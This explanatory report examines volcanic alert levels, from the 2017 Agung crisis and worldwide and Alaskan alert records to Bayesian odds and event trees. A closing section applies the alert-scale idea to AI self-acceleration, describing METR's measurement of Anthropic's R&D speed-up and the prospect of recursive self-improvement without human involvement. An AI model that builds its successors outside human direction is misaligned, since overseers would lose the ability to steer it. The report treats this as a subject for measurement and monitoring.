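| Date | Level | Exclusion zone | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 September 2017 | 2 | 3 km | Heat and steam in the crater; more earthquakes |
| 18 September | 3 | 6 to 7.5 km | Rapid increase in earthquakes, some of them felt |
| 22 September | 4 | 9 to 12 km | Earthquakes at their peak; larger hot area |
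| 29 October | 3 | 6 to 7.5 km | Fewer earthquakes; a month of evacuation |
| 27 November | 4 | 8 to 10 km | Continuous explosions; lava in the crater |
| 4 January 2018 | 4 | 6 km | Fewer explosions |
| 10 February | 3 | 4 km | Fewer explosions and earthquakes; less gas and heat |

### Earthquakes in the wrong place and gas that didn't show

Between 16 and 22 September the number of earthquakes rose from tens to hundreds a day, with more than 800 on the 22nd. Most came from the area between Agung and Batur, another volcano 18 km to the northwest, so it wasn't obvious which volcano was responsible. Because only Agung's crater was steaming and heating up, the team thought that magma under Agung was squeezing the groundwater and making a more distant fault slip.

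The scientists monitoring Agung were right that magma was moving but probably wrong about where. *Dyke intrusion between neighbouring arc volcanoes responsible for 2017 pre-eruptive seismic swarm* (Albino, Biggs and Syahbana, 2019) used satellite images to trace the earthquakes to a steep sheet of magma that had pushed into the rock between Agung and neighbouring Batur. Syahbana and his colleagues estimated that the sheet was about 10 km down. The monitoring scientists did not have that model until February 2018.

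Ground deformation data would have helped in September, but the five positioning stations around Agung had stopped transmitting by 2014. When the team recovered the stations' data in October, they found that one station had moved about 20 mm away from the volcano in August and September, which suggested that magma was collecting deep below. The station had then reversed direction as the earthquakes surged.

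The sulphur dioxide measurements were misleading. Between 1 October and 14 November the team tried 12 times to detect the gas from the ground and found none, although hikers who had ignored the closure reported smelling sulphur. Groundwater had probably dissolved the gas on its way up, as may have happened at Pinatubo. On the morning of 21 November a sensor flown through the plume on a drone detected a large excess of carbon dioxide, which dissolves less easily in water. The first explosion came about nine hours later.

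### The published odds

Five times before Agung erupted, the scientists estimated the chance of an eruption within the next two weeks. They used event trees like the one used at Pinatubo and agreed on the probabilities by discussion.

| Date of forecast | Chance of an eruption within two weeks | Did one follow in that time? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 September | 50%, give or take 10 points | No |
| 23 September | 70%, give or take 10 | No |
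| 2 October | 60%, give or take 10 | No |
| 17 October | 50%, give or take 20 | No |
| 15 November | 40%, give or take 20 | Yes, after six days |

The eruption followed the lowest of the five estimates, but this is weak evidence against the forecasters. The forecasts of 20 September, 2 October and 17 October cover periods that hardly overlap. If all three were correct and independent, the chance of no eruption in any of those periods was 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10%. That is unlikely but not extraordinary, and the forecasts were not really independent because they relied on much of the same evidence.

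The agency drew the September zone mainly for a moderate eruption, rated 3 on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, which runs from 0 to 8. The 1963 eruption rated 5. Computer models showed that pyroclastic flows could travel more than 10 km in under three minutes. In October and November, the team forecast a 30% chance that an eruption, if one came, would rate at least 3, and its September estimates were consistent with that. Multiplying this by the chance of any eruption gives 21% for 23 September, higher than Tomblin's one in eight for a large eruption on Guadeloupe. With about 70,000 people in the zone, moving them was reasonable.

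### Why the level came down

The number of earthquakes dropped sharply on 20 October. In *Mt. Agung Alert Status Lowered* (2017), from Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, the head of the agency, Kasbani, also cited slower ground movement, less heat in satellite images and weaker gas jets in the crater. Another reason, according to Syahbana and his colleagues, was that people had been away for a month. They describe considerable pressure to lower the level and a growing belief that the volcanologists had made a mistake.

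A fall in the number of earthquakes can mean that magma has stalled, as at Spurr, or that it has stopped breaking rock shortly before an eruption, as at Pinatubo. Agung showed signs of both, because its earthquakes were becoming less frequent but also moving closer to the summit. The agency could not keep the alert at Level 4 until it had ruled out an eruption, because that may never be possible at a restless volcano. And if Level 4 meant that an eruption was possible within 24 hours, it did not fit a volcano that had been quietening down for nine days.

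A formal stand-down rule would not have helped much. Pinatubo's original one-week wait would have allowed the agency to lower the alert on 29 October, and the revised two-week wait would have delayed this only until early November. Level 4 would still have been in force on 21 November only if the agency had kept it for more than a month after the earthquakes declined.

Gertisser, Deegan and colleagues (2018), in *When the gods are angry*, write that the probability of an eruption was considered minimal at the end of October. The team's own forecasts contradict this. By the same multiplication as before, the chance of an eruption of at least 3 on the index was 15% on 17 October and still 12% on 15 November. The cost-to-loss rule would justify sending people home after such a small drop only if the later weeks of evacuation cost much more than the first. That is plausible for farmers with crops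 and cattle, but it means the length of the evacuation probably mattered at least as much as the change in risk.

After the agency lowered the alert level, the signs worsened again. The largest earthquake of the crisis, magnitude 4.9, struck on 9 November, and by the 12th instruments were recording tremor and small low-frequency earthquakes near the summit. The agency kept the alert at Level 3, though in hindsight magma was by then less than 5 km below the summit.

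The first explosion, at 5:05 pm on 21 November, sent a plume 700 metres above the summit, according to Chardot, Costa and colleagues (2017), in *Agung Volcano, Bali*. They took it for a steam explosion, although its ash turned out to contain a little fresh magma. The agency kept the alert at Level 3 until the morning of 27 November, six days after the eruption began, and then raised it to the highest level for the second time. By then lava was filling the crater and ash had risen about 6 km above the summit. The innermost 6 to 7.5 km was still off limits, but many people who lived just beyond it had gone home. They were lucky that the eruption started small and the lava stayed in the crater.

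### Changing the zone without changing the level

In October the agency lowered the level and shrank the zone on the same day, cutting the number of villages inside it from 28 to 6, according to Indonesia.travel's *Bali's Mount Agung Alert Status Lowered to Level 3 with Reduced Activities* (2017). In January it shrank the zone to 6 km but kept Level 4. *Hazardous Zone of Mt. Agung Decreased from 8-10 km to 6 km* (2018), from Indonesia's Ministry of Energy and Mineral Resources, explains that Agung was still erupting, but lava was filling the crater slowly and pressure was not increasing, so pyroclastic flows were fairly unlikely. Falling rocks and heavy ash could still reach about 6 km.

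This let people go home without suggesting that the eruption was over. The number of evacuees fell from 70,449 to 53,207 in six days, according to AHA Centre's *Indonesia Mt Agung Update until 9 July 2018* (2017), a running log from Southeast Asia's disaster agency. The volcano agency could perhaps have kept Level 4 with a smaller zone in October too. But the chance of a moderate or large eruption, which was the reason for the wider zone, had not fallen much by then.

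### Cattle, camps and tourists

About half of the September evacuees did not need to leave. Some 70,000 people lived in the 27 villages the agency wanted evacuated, and more than 70,000 others came from 51 villages outside the zone. False reports that an eruption was imminent spread quickly, and some people spent tens of hours in traffic. Officials later asked those from outside the zone to go home, but many were afraid to, as AFP's *Bali volcano evacuees outside red zone fearful to return home* (2017) reported.

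Some farmers sold their livestock at a loss before they left, and others made daily trips into the zone to feed their animals. The authorities moved as many as 30,000 cows to stop those trips. IDMC reports that about 10,000 evacuees suffered from fatigue, stress, cold or uncomfortable shelters. *Interview Survey on the Activities of BPBD, Indonesia during Volcanic Crisis* reports that a disaster official said in March 2018 that 69 people had died of ill health after evacuating, and that the eruption had not killed them. Dozens of people die of illness every month in any population of 140,000, so this figure doesn't show how many deaths the evacuation caused.

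Officials also told Yoshimoto and his colleagues that tourist numbers fell. The government told the public that only the area within 12 km of the crater was dangerous, and the president travelled to Bali to say so. Ash also contributed to the losses by closing Bali's international airport from 26 to 29 November, after a cyclone turned the wind towards it. The closure would have happened at any alert level.

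### Did fewer people leave the second time?

About 130,000 people were in shelters when the agency lowered the level in October, and around 25,000 when it raised the level again on 27 November. That day a disaster agency spokesman said that 40,000 of the 90,000 to 100,000 people in the zone had left (Munthe and Davies, Reuters, 2017). Two days later the count of evacuees was 43,358, according to Tempo's *43,000 People Evacuated Following Bali`s Mount Agung Eruption* (2017). Tens of thousands were refusing to go. VOA's *As Bali Volcano Glows, Thousands of Villagers Refuse to Leave* (2017) describes them as trusting in the gods or protecting their homes and animals.

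People had left faster in September. The number of evacuees passed 63,000 within three days, according to ReliefWeb (2017), and 143,000 within a week. In November it took eight days to reach 67,000. The slower pace fits the idea that the first alert had made people less willing to leave, but the comparison has three problems.

First, September's total includes everyone who left without needing to, and the smaller number in November may partly mean that residents knew better whether they were in danger. Second, the population figures don't match. Officials counted 90,000 to 100,000 people in the November zone but only about 70,000 in the September zone, which was larger. If the lower figure is closer to the truth, almost everyone had left by 5 December, but if the higher one is, about 30% had not. Third, people had also refused to leave in September. Rappler quoted the same spokesman then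 as saying that some were staying because the mountain had not erupted and because they were worried about their livestock, so the livestock explanation was not a result of the first alert.

Some evacuees were better organised the second time. Kompas' *Believe the Bethara Loves Us* (2017) describes families who gathered and left together after bamboo gongs sounded, and who said they had learned from the first alert that danger could come at any time. The village of Tembok took in about 7,000 people in September, amid what its mayor called panic. Some 3,000 arrived in the second wave, in community groups that had agreed on rules for running the shelters. But these accounts come from people who left. Matsumoto and colleagues surveyed 207 households, all in evacuation sites, so their results can't show why others stayed behind.

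Later behaviour also suggests that residents had not generally lost their fear of Agung. On 2 July 2018 an explosion threw glowing rock 2 to 3 km from the summit, and thousands of people fled from outside the 4 km zone without an order. Even so, Syahbana and his colleagues report that some residents had come to believe Agung would not erupt. The lowered alert therefore probably made some people slower to leave in November 2017, but the figures are too poor to estimate how many.

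### When an early alarm counts as false

Whether the alert of 22 September was a false alarm depends on how soon an eruption had to follow it.

| Eruption counts if it comes within | Basis for the period | Verdict on September |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | IDMC's meaning of Level 4 | False alarm |
| Two weeks | The scientists' forecasts | False alarm |
| 37 days | How long Level 4 lasted | False alarm |
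| Two months | None | Correct by one day for the explosion of 21 November; false for the larger explosions from 25 November |
| Three months | None | Correct for both; false for an eruption like that of 1963 |

The September alert was a false alarm under any time window that anyone had stated beforehand. A window of two or three months makes it an early true alarm, but someone who chooses the window after the eruption can make almost any warning count as correct. Rabaul erupted almost ten years after its long alert ended, and it would be absurd to count that as a success for the alert.

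The September earthquakes were a real warning sign. Magma had entered the crust, and Syahbana and his colleagues treat that intrusion as a stage in the rise of the magma that erupted in November. The scientists were right that the volcano was building towards an eruption, but they could not say when. They now wonder whether a long delay should lower the expected size of an eruption more than its probability, and they suggest comparing delays at many volcanoes before choosing a forecast period.

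How far ahead a warning is most useful depends on the precaution. An evacuation protects people only while they are away, so the alarm came too early to help the families who went home in late October. A warning 60 days ahead was early but still useful for preparations that lasted. By late November the team had added seven seismic stations and flown gas sensors on drones, and officials had shelters and communication networks in place.

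## How observatories choose a level, and how often it rises in time

Agung, Pinatubo and Ontake are well known because of how their alerts turned out, so they are a poor guide to how often alerts work. Measuring that requires counting ordinary eruptions too. In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes between 1990 and 2013, and found that the level had risen appropriately before only 19% of the eruptions. The result depends heavily on what counts as a success, and a different definition gives 55% from the same data.

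### The worldwide count

Winson and colleagues began with 291 eruptions at 133 volcanoes. They kept eruptions where an alert scale already existed and the records had no gaps, and left out volcanoes that had been erupting continuously for more than ten years. The remaining eruptions were in eleven countries. These did not include Italy or Iceland, because the researchers could not get their alert records or the levels were not public.

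For each eruption they plotted the alert level from 30 days before the start until the end, and sorted the patterns into five categories.

| Category | What happened to the level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed | It did not rise before or during the eruption | 75 | 39% |
| Too late | It first rose after the eruption began | 76 | 39% |
| Premature | It rose but came down again before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
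| Almost | It rose before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 | 14% |
| Timely | It rose in steps and was suitably high when the eruption began | 10 | 5% |

The 19% combines "almost" and "timely", but some cases are hard to classify. At Agung in 2017, the level came down from 4 to 3 about three weeks before the eruption, which seems to fit "premature" and would count as a failure. But Level 3 was still in force when the eruption began, which seems to fit "almost" and would count as a success.

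A sixth category covers alerts that observatories raised and then lowered without an eruption in the next 30 days. These made up a third of all alerts, or about 59. Winson and colleagues count all of them as correct because the volcano was restless, which brings the share of appropriate alerts to 55%. The score improves partly because it is a share of alerts rather than eruptions, so it excludes the worst failures, the 75 eruptions for which no observatory raised an alert.

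People living near a volcano might prefer to know how often an eruption follows when the alert level rises at a volcano that isn't erupting. In the same data, observatories raised about 102 alerts before any eruption had begun, and an eruption followed while the level was still up in 38 cases, or roughly 37%. That rate is probably too high for volcanoes in general, because the researchers excluded any volcano that had no eruption in the period. Long Valley, for example, would have been excluded because it has had decades of unrest and no eruption.

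Winson and colleagues advise observatories to raise levels more freely, because 151 alerts were late or missing and only five were premature. This comparison understates false alarms, since it leaves out the 59 alerts that no eruption followed. Even with those included, late and missing alerts outnumber premature and false ones by more than two to one. Whether observatories should raise levels more freely depends on how much harm each kind of error does, and many of the missed eruptions were small puffs of ash.

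### Which eruptions get a warning

Larger eruptions are easier to warn about in time. Of the 154 eruptions that rated 2 or less on the Volcanic Explosivity Index, only 3% had a timely alert and 42% had none. Among the 34 that rated 3, 12% had a timely alert and 26% had none. Only six rated 4 or more, too few to support any conclusion.

Alerts were "almost" or "timely" for 29% of eruptions at volcanoes with closed vents and 15% at those with open vents. At an open vent, gas escapes all the time and magma can rise without breaking much rock. At other volcanoes, the vent has closed during decades or centuries of quiet, and magma has to force its way up, which causes more earthquakes.

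Better instruments also seem to help. At volcanoes with one or two seismometers nearby, 14% of alerts were "almost" or "timely", compared with 43% at those with three or four seismometers as well as satellite positioning and gas measurements. But Winson and colleagues used the latest information about each volcano's equipment because they could not find out what had been there at the time. Some observatories may have installed their instruments after an eruption surprised them.

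Volcanoes that erupted more often during the study, giving staff more experience, did not have a higher share of appropriate alerts overall, although there were signs of improvement at open vents. For volcanoes that become active after a long dormancy, where nobody on the staff has seen an eruption, the researchers recommend consulting a worldwide database of past warning signs.

Machine-learning programs trained on records from many volcanoes also depend on one volcano's warning signs resembling another's. A fair test would exclude all of a volcano's records from the training data before trying the program on that volcano. It would also include quiet years, because testing only on the weeks before eruptions cannot measure the rate of false alarms.

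### Alaska's record under a looser rule

*Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018) used a more generous definition of success for 53 eruptions at 20 volcanoes between 1989 and 2017. Any written notice or rise in the colour code counted if it came at any time before the eruption, as long as the unrest had not died down in between. Even so, the observatory succeeded only nine times, or 17%. Most of the authors worked at the observatory, so they were assessing their own work, but they did not assess it favourably.

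The observatory gave advance notice of 7 of the 21 eruptions at volcanoes with a working network of at least four seismometers, but only 2 of the 32 at volcanoes without one. It issued no notice at all for ten of those 32, even during the eruption. All ten were small, and the observatory knows of no harm from them.

As in the worldwide count, warnings came before eruptions more often at quiet volcanoes. The observatory warned of all four magmatic eruptions at monitored volcanoes that had been quiet for more than 15 years before they began: Redoubt in 1989 and 2009, Spurr in 1992 and Augustine in 2005. At monitored volcanoes that erupted more often, it did so for only 3 of 16 eruptions. At Pavlof, one of the most active, it repeatedly raised the alert straight from green to orange or red when an eruption was already under way.

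The length of warning varied widely among the nine successes. At Redoubt, notice came half a day before the 1989 eruption and 130 days before the 2009 one. Under a stricter rule that required orange, the 2009 case would have been borderline, because the code had dropped to yellow and returned to orange only on 15 March 2009, the day Cameron and colleagues give as the eruption's start.

An observatory that never lowered its alert could score almost perfectly under the rule Cameron and colleagues used. Mount Cleveland, in the Aleutians, had 12 eruptions between 2005 and 2017 if activity after a 90-day gap counts as a new eruption. The observatory often kept it at yellow or orange for months or years, so the code was already raised when the volcano erupted again. Cameron and colleagues avoided this problem by treating the 12 as a single eruption. If they had counted the other 11 as separate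 successes, the score for volcanoes without a seismic network would have risen from 2 in 32 to 13 in 43, or 30%, with no improvement in forecasting.

At monitored volcanoes, the code first went from green to yellow in 31 cases. An eruption followed in six of them and was already in progress in eight. In the other 17, there was no eruption, or nobody could be sure there had been one. Leaving out the eight rises that came too late, an eruption followed 6 of 23, or 26%.

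Cameron and colleagues nevertheless list only one false alarm in the observatory's history. They reserve the term for a mistaken red, which happened in October and November 1992, when the observatory twice announced that a large eruption of Spurr was likely within 24 to 48 hours. They don't count a yellow without an eruption as false, because yellow only means the volcano is restless. That is a fair way to judge the observatory, but an airline that wants to know how well yellow predicts an eruption needs the 26% figure.

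### How often unrest ends in an eruption

The chance of an eruption after a rise to yellow depends partly on how much unrest it takes to raise the code. In *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century*, Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann (2013) reviewed the Smithsonian Institution's reports from January 2000 to July 2011. They found 228 volcanoes with unrest, which they counted whether or not there was an alert.

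About half of the restless stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones such as Agung, went on to erupt, as did about half of the large calderas. Newhall and Dzurisin had earlier found a similar share for calderas, 48%. Among shield volcanoes, which are broad and gently sloping like those in Hawaii, the share was 78%, though the length of unrest was known for only nine of them.

The overall share of volcanoes that erupted varies with the records used. It was 46% (61 of 134) where the researchers could tell how long the unrest had lasted, and 68% (135 of 198) where they knew how long the volcano had been quiet since its previous eruption. Both are well above Alaska's 26%. One likely reason is that the Smithsonian's reports are less likely to include unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption, as Phillipson and colleagues acknowledge. The Alaskan observatory records every rise in its own code, including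 those for slight unrest.

None of these shares gives the chance of an eruption in the next day or week. Stratovolcanoes that erupted had been restless for a median of 35 days. If half of restless stratovolcanoes erupt, and half of those erupt within 35 days, then about a quarter erupt in that time, or less than 1% a day on average. A level that means an eruption is possible within 24 hours therefore needs much stronger evidence than unrest alone.

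### What another sign adds

On Guadeloupe, how strongly a report of fresh glass suggested rising magma depended on how often such reports came when no magma was rising. The chance of an eruption after a new sign also depends on how likely one was before the sign appeared, which statisticians call the prior or base rate.

The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance of an eruption divided by the chance of no eruption. Sheldrake, Aspinall and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding causality and uncertainty in volcanic observations*, used this form of Bayes' rule to forecast activity at Soufrière Hills, the volcano on Montserrat:

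new odds = old odds × (how often the sign appears before eruptions ÷ how often it appears without one)

Suppose a sign appears before 80% of eruptions and in 20% of harmless episodes. Seeing that sign multiplies the odds of an eruption by 80 ÷ 20, or 4, whatever the odds were before. The table applies this multiplier to several starting points.

| Starting point | Chance before the sign | Old odds | New odds | Chance after the sign |
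|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented low prior | 10% | 1 to 9 | 4 to 9 | 31% |
| Alaskan rises to yellow | 26% | 6 to 17 | 24 to 17 | 59% |
| Restless volcanoes with known length of unrest | 46% | 61 to 73 | 244 to 73 | 77% |
| Invented even chance | 50% | 1 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Restless volcanoes with known quiet period | 68% | 135 to 63 | 540 to 63 | 90% |

The same sign leaves an eruption unlikely in the first row and nearly certain in the last. Two scientists who agree on how to interpret an earthquake swarm could still want different alert levels if, before the swarm, one put the chance of an eruption at 10% and the other at 50%. Something similar happened on Montserrat in October 2013, when Sheldrake and colleagues asked a group of experts when Soufrière Hills would next erupt. The experts largely agreed on how to read the volcano's current behaviour but were much less certain about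 how to apply the long-term record of similar volcanoes.

Observatories need to be careful when using the published shares as starting points. If an observatory raised the code to yellow because of earthquakes, the 26% already includes their effect, so using them to multiply the odds again would count them twice. The odds should change only with new information, such as a gas measurement. A second independent sign of the same strength would raise the 10% in the first row to 64%, but the rise would be smaller if both signs had the same cause, as when hot groundwater produces both earthquakes and swelling ground.

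The 80% and 20% are also hard to measure at a real volcano. Working out how often a sign appears in harmless episodes requires good records of those episodes, which observers are less likely to report.

### Fixed criteria and discussion

No observatory in these cases sets its levels by calculation alone. Even where numerical thresholds existed, as at Long Valley and Ontake, staff could depart from them.

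The Alaska Volcano Observatory relies more on discussion. One scientist on duty checks satellite and camera images, another checks earthquakes and low-frequency sound, and a third puts the evidence together and talks to other agencies. When an eruption is imminent or under way, duty staff can issue warnings themselves, because the usual group discussion would take too long. The official definitions are the same for every volcano, but staff use what they know of a volcano's past to decide what each colour requires there.

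Fixed criteria are useful when people want an answer before the evidence is in. On Montserrat, scientists would declare the eruption over only if three conditions had all held for at least a year: no low-frequency earthquakes of the kind linked to moving magma, average sulphur dioxide emissions below 50 tonnes a day, and no ground movement that suggested pressure deep below. By October 2013 the volcano had been quiet for twice as long as any earlier pause, and people wanted to develop businesses. The scientists could cite criteria agreed beforehand and did not have to rely only on their own caution.

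Choosing a level by discussion lets scientists use evidence that no rule foresaw, but it also lets concerns other than the evidence influence the choice. Between 2007 and 2009 Fearnley interviewed 93 scientists and alert users connected with the five American observatories. Many users told her that observatories felt discouraged from issuing an alert until they were more certain, because a level counts as a formal warning under US law. Fearnley and Beaven report that users would have preferred to get the news early, even if it was uncertain. A Forest Service official recalled that in 2004 people debated the wording of a three-sentence statement when he only needed to know that something had changed. Scientists could avoid some of this delay by telephoning, because a call was not an official warning.

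The number of people in danger also seems to influence the decision. In one unnamed, densely populated country, Winson and colleagues found that 45% of alerts were "almost" or "timely" at volcanoes with more than a million people within 30 km, compared with about 21% at the others. They also cite the Indonesian volcano Sinabung, where the agency did not go to the highest level in 2013 even when ash rose 7 to 10 km, because there was little danger to people on the ground. It waited until a lava dome seemed likely to collapse, when evacuation would be worth the disruption. The judges in the Ontake case thought that the number of people nearby should hardly affect the level. Sinabung is a reasonable exception, because in Indonesia the highest level is an instruction to leave.

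Some of the reasoning behind an alert level may never be written down. Potter, Jolly and colleagues (2014), in *Communicating the status of volcanic activity*, interviewed 19 scientists and 13 users of New Zealand's alerts. Potter also spent three years among the volcanologists at GNS Science, including during the eruptions of 2012. The team concluded that many of the influences on a decision came from tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and find hard to explain. Filming may have changed the discussions a little, since some people sat out of the camera's view and seemed to hold back. The researchers thought the effect on their findings was insignificant because they recorded only a small share of the meetings.

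### One scale for every volcano

The USGS adopted its standard scale in 2006 for mainly administrative reasons. Fearnley and Beaven list the spread of the aviation colour code, the reform of American emergency management after the attacks of 11 September 2001, state officials' need for consistent terms, and the agency's wish for a clearer message. These reasons are sensible, since an official responsible for several volcanoes has only one scale to learn, but they have little to do with whether the same scale suits volcanoes that behave differently.

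The same alert colour can signal different hazards at different volcanoes, as one pilot found. He was used to Alaska, where orange often meant that an explosive, ashy eruption might be coming. When he learned on a flight to Hawaii that Kīlauea was at orange, he expected a diversion or an ash warning, but there was neither and he landed normally. Kīlauea was erupting, but its ash plume was so small that it affected only low flights close to the volcano. The observatory had used the colour correctly. However, if the pilot had concluded that orange was nothing to worry about, he could have been in danger on his next flight over Alaska.

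Some American observatories have developed separate scales for hazards that the standard alert scale does not cover, such as volcanic gas in Hawaii and mudflows in the Cascades. At Popocatépetl, Mexico uses seven levels for emergency officials and three colours for the public.

Fearnley and Beaven advise against further standardisation. They argue that the American scale works because scientists still telephone officials, meet them and write plans with them. Their interviews support the value of those contacts, but not the claim that a common scale does harm. New Zealand had good reason to combine its two scales in 2014, since the same number had meant an eruption at some volcanoes and only unrest at others. Alaska's practice seems a good compromise, because each level means the same thing across the country but the evidence needed to reach it differs by volcano.

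### How an event tree works

The probability tree that scientists drew for Pinatubo was an event tree. Each probability in such a tree assumes that the earlier answers on the same branch are true. An invented tree for the coming month might look like this:

1. Is the volcano restless? It is, so the probability is 100%.
2. Is magma causing the unrest? The experts say 60%.
3. Will the volcano erupt? They say 30% if magma is the cause, and 5% if it is only hot groundwater.
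4. Would a magmatic eruption be large? They say 25%.
5. Would a large eruption send pyroclastic flows as far as the village? They say 40%.

The chance of a magmatic eruption is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%, and the chance of a steam explosion is 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%. Together they give a 20% chance of some kind of eruption. The chance that flows will reach the village is 0.18 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 1.8%.

These two results call for different actions under the earlier thresholds of 1% for closing a summit path and 20% for evacuating a town. The path should close, because any eruption could kill someone near the vent, but at 1.8% the villagers should stay.

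New evidence changes only the steps it bears on. If a flight to measure gas raised the chance that magma was involved from 60% to 90%, the chance of any eruption would rise to 27.5% and the danger to the village to 2.7%. Anyone who disagreed could point to the step they thought was wrong, which is much harder with a single overall impression.

A computer can recalculate the chances of magmatic unrest and of an eruption every day. Scientists tried this in a blind exercise at Campi Flegrei in February 2014, in which one group invented the volcano's behaviour and others had to interpret it. *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels* (Papale, 2017) plots the daily results over the last five months of the simulated crisis. The exercise tested how scientists respond to a crisis, but it couldn't test whether the probabilities would be right for a real volcano, because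 the data were simulated.

Event trees work forward from the signs to the outcome. The Bayesian network for Guadeloupe also modelled the hidden movement of magma that produced the signs. Event trees are easier to draw up in a hurry, but the Alaska Volcano Observatory still uses them only for some episodes. More often, it asks its staff for their opinions in a meeting or conference call.

### Levels tied to probabilities

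Papale objects to alert levels because they make scientists seem better at predicting eruptions than they are. A step from Level 2 to Level 3 suggests an eruption is getting closer even when nobody can tell whether it is. Under his alternative, scientists would publish only probabilities but would still talk with officials. A diagram in his paper shows the two groups in constant exchange, so that they share a language and trust one another.

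Fearnley and Beaven agree with part of this. A scientist in Hawaii told Fearnley that choosing a level forces staff to think about alert levels instead of the science. But they blame the attempt to reduce a complicated situation to a single sequence of levels, and they doubt that officials could use a probability without discussing what it meant. The emergency managers in the interviews had worries that no forecast could resolve, such as where evacuees would live and whether anyone would listen.

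A compromise would keep the levels but state a probability and period for each. Level 2 might start at a 1% chance of eruption within a month, Level 3 at 5% and Level 4 at 20%. Winson and colleagues also favour using probabilities in a crisis, partly because they could offset a scientist's fear of raising a false alarm.

Such a scale would also have to specify which event it refers to. The invented volcano above has a 20% chance of any eruption, which would put it at Level 4, but a 1.8% chance of flows reaching the village, which would put it at Level 2. Walkers on the summit need the first figure, and villagers need the second. A single level for the whole volcano would mislead one of these groups, but separate levels for each zone, as on Montserrat, could avoid this.

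The estimates may also be too rough for exact boundaries between levels. At Agung in 2017, scientists gave a 50% chance of an eruption within two weeks, with a margin of 10 percentage points in September and 20 in October. If the boundary between two levels had been 50%, each forecast would have fitted either level. Papale's objection to levels also applies to probabilities, since a bare "50%" can imply more knowledge than anyone has. But scientists can publish a range with a number, which is hard to do with a colour.

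If observatories stated probabilities, outsiders could check their forecasts. If an observatory gave a 20% chance of an eruption on 50 occasions, about ten eruptions should follow, and three or 25 would suggest that its estimates were off. A single observatory would take a long time to make enough forecasts for this check. Alaska's observatory watches more volcanoes than most, but it raised a monitored volcano from green to yellow only 31 times in nearly three decades. A useful check would therefore have to combine forecasts from many countries, which would all need to define "eruption" and "in time" the same way.

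## Early signs of AI self-acceleration read as an alert scale

Volcanologists can estimate how often unrest ends in an eruption because they have past eruptions to count. Nobody can do this for AI self-acceleration, in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, a model would build its successor with no human involvement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote on 30 November 2026 that today's AI can't do this but may be able to in the near future, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

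On an alert scale, that extreme case would be the eruption, and faster research under human direction would be the unrest. By the end of November, there was fairly strong evidence of this kind of speedup at Anthropic and much less evidence about other companies.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best measurement comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Anthropic let a small METR team study its internal data for 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interview about 15 employees. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

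METR tracked the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* After also weighing other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

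The estimated speed-up depends on which models and methods are used. The table compares METR's figures with earlier estimates by Anthropic. Two of METR's figures come from *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). Anthropic published its estimates in system cards, the safety reports that developers issue with new models, and the blogger thezvi cites them in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

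| Estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card (September 2026) | At least 1.5 times |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
| METR, from the index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 times (1.3 to 3) |
| METR, range across ways of analysing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |

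Three of the models behind the 1.9 figure were not public. They finished training between July and October, and they change the result a lot. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see a single jump, at a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

The lower figure of 1.4 may reflect Anthropic catching up with its main rival, OpenAI, which it used to trail on the public version of the index. A company that is catching up can improve unusually fast for a while without any feedback from its own AI. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi considers it possible that this explains the change in Anthropic's trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two caveats from METR. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow,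 which would inflate any comparison with it.

METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, although other factors probably mattered more when the pace first picked up in late 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR's full reasoning is not public because Anthropic removed most of the evidence behind the estimate.

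The 80% matters when a threshold is set at a doubling of the pace. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. That meets the threshold if the whole increase counts, but falls just short if only AI's part does.

People still direct the work. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. METR did see signs that autonomous work would soon play a larger role.

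### Other signs and how they can mislead

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models rated the work, and the figure depends on how they distinguished leading it from helping with it. Employees told METR that research was advancing mainly with AI assistance.

Claude also writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. This share is easy to count but is a poor measure of research speed, because writing code is only one step. Suppose a researcher spends half her time writing code, and AI makes that part ten times faster. She finishes a project 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding could only double her speed. Anthropic ran into this limit when people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its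 own code*.

Extra code can also be wasted. A reader replying to an analysis by METR researcher Thomas Kwa wrote that his company could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

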